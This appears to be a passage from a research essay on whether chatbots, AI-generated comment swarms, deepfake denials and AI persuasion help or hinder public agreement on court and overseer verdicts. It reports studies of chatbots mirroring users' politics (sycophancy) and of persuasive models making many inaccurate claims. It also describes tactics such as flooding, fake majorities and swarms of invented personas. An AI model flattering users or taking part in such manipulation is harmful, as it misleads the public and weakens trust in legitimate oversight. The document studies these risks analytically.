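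Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Matthews thinks this is because developers train these models in similar ways on similar text, and because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. Matthews doesn't assume that people converge on the truth. Network television also kept opinions within narrow limits, and in 1961 CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging racial segregation on buses.

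The philosopher Dan Williams develops the argument further in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, which the Ukrainian site Hvylya summarizes. His slogan is "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it". In a passage quoted in the From Arse to Elbow blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), Williams adds that people might accept what a chatbot tells them because it can pass on expert opinion without threatening their status, whereas human experts can seem condescending when they correct someone.

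In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to test the idea with survey data on Americans' political views. On average, all the chatbots tested moved people away from the most extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. They did so even when they knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as those about rigged elections, which people who post on social media are more likely to believe than the general population.

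A critique by the technologist James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026) shows how much this result depends on an assumption about how far chatbots sway users. Language models played the users, and Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's opening position and 20% on the chatbot's answer. Rosen-Birch objects that the study cited for the 20% figure tested chatbots that researchers had told to be persuasive.

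On an opinion scale from 0 to 10, for example, the formula moves a hardliner at 10 to 9 after a neutral answer of 5, and to 9.8 after a flattering answer of 9. It must move people at the ends of the scale inwards unless the chatbot's answers are as extreme as their opinions. Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots give more moderate answers than hardliners would is useful, but the exercise does not test whether real hardliners change their minds.

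From Arse to Elbow objects to convergence itself, arguing that chatbots repeat conventional wisdom and so push aside unorthodox views, some of which will turn out to be right. This could be a problem for an overseer whose finding surprises everyone. A chatbot that relies on established opinion will probably support a supreme court whose rulings the press treats as authoritative, but may be less helpful to a little-known evaluator who is the first to accuse a respected company.

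Chatbots could also reduce a court ruling's influence on public opinion by carefully balancing the arguments for and against it, even if their answers are entirely accurate. When Linos and Twist gave Americans arguments from both sides of a Supreme Court case, the Court's decision no longer shifted their opinions.

### Whether everyone gets the same answer

Matthews's argument depends on chatbots treating users alike. They may not, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Matthews names the resulting flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as the biggest reason for doubt.

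Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured how six AI systems responded to users' political identities across 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. As a check, some users asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system adapted its answer to the user.

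On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT took a position with every user and mirrored the user's own.
- Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone.
- Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but it did not adopt their views.
- Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

Five of the six systems gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism, where there is a scientific or moral consensus. Grok adapted most to climate sceptics.

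Timoneda did not test questions about court rulings, which could fall into either category. Most systems would probably give everyone the same answer about whether a court ruled against the government, because that is a matter of record. Questions about whether the court was biased, or whether officials should obey it, may be closer to those about abortion. People might then agree about what the court decided while their chatbots encouraged opposite views of whether the decision deserves respect.

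Matthews expects serious divergence only for a minority of users who have given a chatbot a lot of context. Timoneda's users gave very little, but some small talk was enough to change the answers on abortion. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could start with much more context. Timoneda also found that Grok adapted its answers on gun control to users who had said nothing about guns, so it was inferring their views on guns from their general politics.

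Answers can also change over time. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but the later Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Two friends who asked a few months apart might have got different answers from what looked like the same product.

People on different political sides may also choose different chatbots. In Stray (2026), *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 people rated AI answers to controversial questions. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. On X, people who ask Grok to check facts are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. If this sorting goes further, each side could come to share its own chatbot's account of the news.

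### How wide a range of claims people get

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 AI systems with Google search. The researchers asked each system about 155 topics using 200 differently worded prompts, such as a request for an essay. Software then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers calculated an effective number of claims per topic, the same way Lee and colleagues counted topics.

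Every AI system tested gave a narrower range of claims than the top 40 pages of Google results. GPT-5, the most varied system, had an effective number of claims of about 2,600, compared with 3,100 for Google. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) similarly found that leading models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid.

Both papers treat a narrow range of claims as a danger to knowledge, but it can also help people act together. If a chatbot makes fewer different claims about a ruling, two people who ask about it in different words are more likely to hear the same things. However, the most common claims in Wright and colleagues' data were general, so people might have the basic facts of a case in common but not the details that affect what they should do, such as whether the ruling takes effect at once.

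The range also seems to be getting wider. It grew with newer versions in three of the four model families that Wright and colleagues tested, and grew further when the models could retrieve web pages. Answers about news depend on retrieval, so they may vary more than answers from a model's memory. But the study used its own retrieval set-up instead of commercial search products, and all the events it covered took place before the models' training ended, so it can't show how much answers about a new verdict vary.

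### Mistakes that everyone hears

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest study of errors in AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and problems with sources in 31%. Not all of these answers were false, since an answer can state accurate facts but credit them to the wrong outlet.

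The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the original figures. Models have improved a good deal since that research was done, so its 45% figure is a poor guide to how often they make errors now.

Smaller tests from 2026 had mixed results. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that AI summaries above search results did worse. The British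 fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models, even about claims it had already publicly corrected. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

An error does more damage to joint action when more people receive the same one. If a chatbot wrongly tells a random one in ten users that a higher court has suspended a ruling, the other nine still hear the truth, which is enough for joint action that needs half the public. But if the mistake comes from a misleading article that the system retrieves every time, every user hears it. Chatbots are attractive as a source of shared knowledge because they give users the same answers, but this also makes such mistakes more serious.

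### Private answers and public replies

Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot whether a court has ruled against the government, and all get the same correct answer. They now have mutual knowledge of the ruling but not common knowledge, because none of them has seen anyone else's conversation.

Discussions of convergence often leave out this difference. People who learn of a ruling from identical chatbot answers are no better placed than the feed readers in the earlier example, who stayed at home because they couldn't tell how many others had seen it.

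Identical chatbot answers could help people act together if they knew that everyone who asked got the same answer and that most others had asked. Lawyers who all used the same research tool might be able to assume this, but the general public can't, since only one person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people tend to overestimate what others know, so some might act on a private answer anyway.

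Grok's replies on X are different because they are public. A user can tag Grok under any post, and the answer appears in the thread. Everyone who reads it can tell that others can read it too. In the thread about Renee Good, people who hated Grok's answer knew that their opponents could see it. This can create common knowledge of what Grok said, even among people who disagree about whether it was right.

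Many people ask Grok to check facts on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check facts on X between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million over the two months. Grok typically answered within a minute.

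However, few people see most of these public answers. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X introduced the feature. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of requests came in the middle of existing threads, where casual readers are unlikely to see them. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work "more as a private resource" than as a public intervention. Still, an answer under a famous person's post about a major ruling could reach far more people.

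Readers must also be willing to believe the answer. In an early version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 54.5% of posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64%. In a later version with more posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated images and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

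Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A reader who knows this might accept Grok's account of a ruling and still expect many supporters of one party to reject it. Grok also gives readers little help in checking its answers. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

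Wack and Warren included a question about second-order beliefs, which most research on chatbots leaves out. They asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok tells people that a claim they have questioned is true. The median respondent chose the range from 45% to 54%. Grok had judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, excluding posts on which it gave no clear answer. The public therefore has a fairly good idea of how often Grok tells other people that a claim is true, though this doesn't mean they could guess its answer about a particular claim.

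Access to Grok may also be worst when a verdict is new. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, and a major ruling could easily raise demand to that level.

X has another system that is better suited to creating common knowledge. Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write and rate, and X shows the successful ones directly beneath a post, where everyone who sees the post can read them. But only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's study had a note, and it typically appeared about seven hours after someone first asked Grok. X also displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, and X displayed none of them. If someone truthfully reports that a court ruled against the government and readers doubt it, X has no way to display a note confirming the report.

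## AI-generated counter-narratives and fake majorities

A truthful post about a ruling may sit above hundreds of replies that dispute it. Readers can get some idea of what the public thinks from replies that real people wrote, but replies written by software give them a false impression of public opinion.

An operator that has lost a case could still use AI-generated material to keep people from agreeing on the verdict. It could bury the verdict under other material. The main effect would be that some people see the verdict and others don't. It could fake mass disagreement, so that people who accept the verdict think they are outnumbered. Or it could suggest that AI fabricated the real evidence, which would make the evidence easier to deny and weaken belief in the verdict.

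### Why confusion steadies an autocracy

In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) treat a political system as an information system that can be attacked. They ask why the same disinformation campaigns stabilize Russia but destabilize the United States. Their summary of the paper, *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), distinguishes common political knowledge, which people in a society broadly agree on, such as who rules and how elections work, from contested political knowledge, which they disagree about, such as what the tax rules should be. "Common" has a looser meaning here than in game theory, since people can agree that votes count without each knowing that the others agree.

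An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, but it benefits if nobody knows which opposition groups exist, how much support they have or who might join forces with them. Before the Arab Spring, Tunisia's government required citizens to support it in public, which made it hard for them to know how many others hated it. Facebook let them find out, and helped them organize mass demonstrations once an incident sparked a protest.

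Citizens of a democracy can safely disagree about who should govern as long as they agree on how to choose. They also need to know who the political actors are and what they stand for. A flood of false claims and fake voices therefore undermines a democracy, because it makes citizens doubt election results and wonder which voices belong to real people. In an autocracy, the same flood helps the ruler by keeping opponents from finding one another.

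In the regime-change game, this kind of confusion helps a ruler only if the ruler's strength and the penalty for resisting are high enough in combination. That is more likely in an autocracy, where resisters risk prison or worse.

A party that loses a court case in a democracy is in much the same position as the autocrat. Even if everyone agrees that the court exists and has ruled, the losing party benefits if nobody can tell who accepts the ruling and who would stop cooperating over it. Farrell and Schneier argue that democracies should take attacks by insiders on common political knowledge as seriously as attacks by foreigners, and a party that wants to discredit a domestic court will usually be an insider.

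### Burying a verdict

In *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts described a technique called flooding, in which a government puts out so much other material that people are less likely to come across what it wants them to miss. A ban can alert people that the government is hiding something, but flooding usually doesn't.

In 2017, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. They used leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts that people working for the government had written while posing as ordinary citizens.

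Most of the posts praised the country, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. Hardly any argued with the government's critics, although many observers had assumed that the writers did this. The posts came in bursts, including one after riots in Xinjiang in 2013 and another after an explosion at a railway station there in 2014. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to change the subject when people might act together. This matched their earlier finding that Chinese censors tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government but removed posts that might prompt collective action, whether or not they were critical.

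The figure of 448 million is an extrapolation from one district's records, and the study counted posts without measuring their effect on readers. But the study shows that a government with ample means to argue back chose to distract people instead.

The Chinese operation needed a large workforce, which a language model could largely replace. But generating more text does not guarantee readers, because feeds rank posts and most posts reach almost nobody. People would probably still hear about a supreme court ruling against a president, however many posts were generated to distract from it, since every broadcaster would lead with it. An evaluator's technical report on a company might get a day of coverage, and generated posts could much more easily keep people from noticing it.

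An operator could also flood the overseer with submissions. After the 2020 US election, coordinated activists sent local election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that public bodies rely on the effort it takes to write an appeal or a complaint, which keeps the number within what staff can read. With AI, one person can produce thousands of plausible submissions, each worded differently, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them. An agency could use AI to sort them, but sorting errors would then determine who gets a hearing. The Maricopa activists did not use AI, so the case shows that the weakness exists but not how much AI adds to it.

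### Swarms of invented people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, describe how an attacker might fake a majority. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep the same identities and memories over time;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt as people and platforms respond;
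- need little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts posted near-identical messages on a schedule, so platforms could detect them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Members of an AI swarm could use different slang, keep different hours and disagree about small things. They could join separate communities and promote the same conclusion in each, so that a reader who checked several communities would find apparently unconnected people who all thought, for example, that a court was corrupt. They could also like each other's posts. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus", and they argue that people update their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence.

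Faking a majority takes far less work than creating one. Suppose 70% of a country's 60 million adults accept a ruling. An operator would have to change the minds of more than 12 million of them to make acceptance a minority view. But if 1,000 adults who are representative of the country each post one comment on a news report about the ruling, 700 comments will support it and 300 will oppose it. The operator would need to add only 401 AI-generated comments opposing the ruling to make most of the thread oppose it.

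The paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence covers only the separate capabilities that a swarm would combine. Other researchers have found that people rate some AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and that language models can change firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations. The paper's claims about swarms themselves are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues say that swarms could run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages, and could gradually increase doubt about courts, electoral commissions and statistics offices. They call these forecasts "conditional claims" and say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. They also expect some people to respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets.

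Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-measured campaign from before generative AI, on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the limits of relying on human staff, which AI could remove. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the lack of a detected effect on opinions doesn't prove that it failed.

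*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories under their names. The operatives tried to place the stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them. Borrowing a real newspaper's credibility may be more effective than posting hundreds of anonymous comments. But seven invented reporters are far fewer than the thousands of personas in the forecast, and the figures don't measure whether the stories changed anyone's mind.

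Some campaigns seem to target chatbots. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer from this that the sites are mainly meant for the software that collects text for language models. If a chatbot treated the copies as independent reports, it could give many people the same false account of a ruling, in private conversations where nobody else would see the mistake.

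### Calling real evidence fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that pictures of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photographs, as the Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out. According to Poynter (2024), Trump also dismissed a genuine montage of his gaffes as AI, and Mark Robinson, North Carolina's lieutenant governor, did the same with a report about comments on a pornography forum. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites a September 2025 Associated Press report that Trump blamed AI for a video of items being thrown from the White House after his team had indicated it was real.

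The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of calling true evidence fake the "liar's dividend". A guilty person can do this more plausibly once people know that convincing fakes exist. Trump's claim that a picture of Harris's crowd was fake was unusual because a picture of a crowd is evidence of how many other people support a candidate. Anyone who believed him would have lowered their estimate of her support, whatever they thought of her.

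In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from claiming that true stories about them are false. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician claimed the story was false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents. A control group read no response.

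Two of the experiments presented the scandal as either text or video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with no response.

| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are to blame | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

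In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. After either false claim, the share was 32 to 34%. The claims worked on members of the politician's own party, on independents and, to a lesser extent, on supporters of the other party.

It was harder to make people doubt what they had seen on video than what they had read. But overseers work mostly with text. A court publishes a written judgment, and an evaluator publishes a report that may rest on logs and transcripts. A losing party can hardly deny that a supreme court has ruled, but it can say that somebody fabricated the documents behind the ruling. This evidence suggests that people are more likely to believe such a claim about documents than about video.

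It is less clear why the claims worked. In the last experiment, 44% of the control group believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35 or 36% of those shown a false claim. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no significant change. Some participants may therefore have become more supportive of the politician while still believing the story. Trust in the media was no lower after a false claim than after no response.

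Schiff and colleagues also compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. Its advantage over a plain denial, 0.06, was not statistically significant, which leaves open whether it works any better than the denials politicians used long before deepfakes.

In another of the experiments, some participants saw a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim, and their extra support disappeared. A verdict might have the same effect if people trust the overseer. But the false claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison, so there was little extra support to remove.

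Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly German students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. They rated leadership ability at 4.1 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, and about 3.0 after the apology.

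The difference in ratings is large, but the apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk, which would lower most people's opinion of the politician. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, but this belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

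Denials can also fail in public. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted that a recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most people who discussed the claim rejected it, because the recording contained insider jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not produce. Anyone who read those replies could see that others were unconvinced. That argument would be weaker now that AI has improved, and chatbots may not help people settle the question. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, which Ahmed describes, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

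An operator might also use deepfakes against the overseer. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fake videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected they were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. A fabricated clip of a judge taking a bribe could plausibly have the same effect, though the study did not test videos of judges.

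### The sceptics' evidence

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI had far less influence on the 2024 elections than many experts had predicted. Among its reasons are the difficulty of reaching people who already have too much to read and watch and, above all, the difficulty of changing votes with any technology. It cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. An eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at 2 million voters had only small effects on turnout.

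In an experiment that comes closer to testing whether people accept an official outcome, researchers removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on how legitimate those users thought the election was, or on their knowledge, turnout or opinion of the candidates.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test because campaigns had by then adopted AI on a large scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, partly because that figure was only about $50,000, as reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the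 waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Simon and Altay put total spending in the 2024 election cycle at more than $15 billion, so $187 million would have been a little over 1% of it.

Harvard's Ash Center looked for damage from deepfakes and reported that, as of late October, there were "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". Kotran (2026) quotes this finding in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* and admits to having once been more pessimistic about deepfakes. But *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data in which election officials said one of their main concerns was that AI-generated content might undermine public trust in elections. These data don't show that trust has fallen.

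Together these findings make it hard to argue that AI-generated material has already changed the result of a major election by deceiving voters. They are weaker evidence about swarms, because campaigns buy advertisements openly, while a swarm works only if people don't notice it, so a successful one would not become a standout story. This is a reason to keep looking for swarms, but the absence of known cases is not evidence that they are operating. The Ash Center also reported before polling day, so its findings don't cover the period after the count, when a losing candidate has most reason to contest an official result.

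### From votes to expectations

The sceptics' evidence about voting is of limited use for judging enforcement that depends on coordination. A person who votes for a losing candidate is not penalised for being in the minority, so they have little need to guess what others will do. But a civil servant who refuses an unlawful order may lose their career if nobody else refuses. A fake majority could therefore lead that civil servant to obey by making it seem that others will not refuse, without changing any votes or private opinions.

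Suppose a court has ruled against a ruler, and people who accept the ruling will resist him only if they think there is at least a 40% chance that most of the public accepts it too. Maya accepts it and starts out 80% sure that most others do. She then reads the comments under a news report, which she assumes reflect the majority view nine times out of ten. If they are mostly hostile to the ruling, her estimate falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. That is below the threshold, so she stays at home. She still accepts the ruling, so a survey of her opinion of it would not detect the comments' effect.

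If Maya knows about swarms, she can discount what she reads. Suppose she thinks a swarm has made half of all such threads hostile, whatever the public believes. Her estimate then falls only to about 70%, which is enough for her to resist. But she must also consider how other people interpret the comments. If she thinks they take the comments at face value, she will expect them to stay at home, so she should stay at home too.

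Simon and Altay explain the widespread fears about AI and elections by the "third-person effect", a well-documented tendency to believe that propaganda and misinformation influence others more than oneself. In a coordination problem, such fears can do harm even if they are mistaken, because people who wrongly think that everyone else has fallen for a counter-narrative have less reason to act. Repeated warnings about AI manipulation might therefore weaken enforcement in a way that the manipulation itself does not.

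Suspicion does further harm when people start out pessimistic. Suppose Maya is only 20% sure that most people accept the ruling, and then sees mostly supportive comments. If she trusts them, her estimate rises to 69% and she resists. If she thinks that swarms control half of all threads and are equally likely to take either side, it rises only to 37% and she stays at home. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome exposure, because people who learn of one fake crowd may doubt the next real one. People could then dismiss a court's real supporters as bots.

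It is uncertain whether real people reason like Maya. The liar's dividend experiments measured what participants themselves believed and would do, and the field experiments on campaigning mostly measured votes, turnout and attitudes. Neither measured what people expected others to do about a verdict. The soap opera experiment in Oaxaca gives some reason for doubt, because hearing privately what neighbours thought had no detectable effect on villagers. Being told what others think may not be very persuasive on its own. Comments under a news report could have more influence, because readers know that others can see them too.

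People who can check on one another in person would also be harder for a swarm to mislead. Thousands of fake lawyers online would probably not have changed what Pakistan's lawyers expected of their colleagues, but consumers deciding whether to boycott a company may have little evidence of what other consumers will do besides online comments.

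## AI persuasion and the time a verdict needs to settle

A fake crowd misleads people about what others think, but a chatbot can also be used to try to change their own views by arguing with them in private. An operator that had lost a case might use one on people who accept the verdict, to persuade them that the court got it wrong. Whether this would prevent joint action depends on how many people the chatbot persuades and whether they stay persuaded until it is time to act.

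### What happens when people argue with an AI

An early result was encouraging for overseers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The model gave each person evidence against their theory, while a control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theories reduced belief by about 20%, so a belief rating of 80 out of 100 would typically have dropped to about 64.

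In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explained that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September and report that the direction and size of the effect match the original. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments. But models can also increase belief in conspiracies, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

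Most later experiments concern ordinary political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed people's ratings 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

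In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

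Two studies compared AI with the people who persuade voters now. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch an unrelated video. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

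In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. Compared with a neutral chat with ChatGPT, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points on the agreement scale, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the AI models by about 14 on average. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

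People can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The control group again had a neutral chat with an AI.

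The table gives the main results. The US election figure comes from *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by AEI, an American think tank.

| Study | Participants | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 2,094 | Belief about 20% lower | Still present after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
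| Lin and colleagues, US election | Over 2,000 | Likely Trump voters 3.9 points closer to Harris | About a third left after more than a month, across the experiments |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 12,988 | 20.3 points (immigration), 13.6 points (minimum wage) | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human experts | 2,782 questioned again later | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
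| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, petitions | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed | – |

These effects are reported in different units. Chen and colleagues' figures, like those for petitions, are shares of people, while most of the others are average movements on a rating scale. A 13-point movement on such a scale does not mean that 13% of people changed sides.

None of these studies was designed to test whether people accept a verdict. The smallest effect in the table concerns a presidential candidate, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds. People would probably have similarly firm opinions about a famous politician who was the subject of a ruling. They may have no opinion about a technical finding against a company, and a chatbot might move them much further.

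### Many facts, some of them false

The AI models were usually most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

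The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say.

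The models were less accurate when they said more. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under the other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate.

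False claims did not persuade people any better than true ones. When researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. Participants were poor at noticing them. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

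An operator contesting a verdict might therefore have little need to lie. A long judgment contains many facts, and a chatbot could pick out the dissenting opinion, a delay in the proceedings and a witness who changed their account. Each point might be true, but together they could still give a listener a mistaken view of the case.

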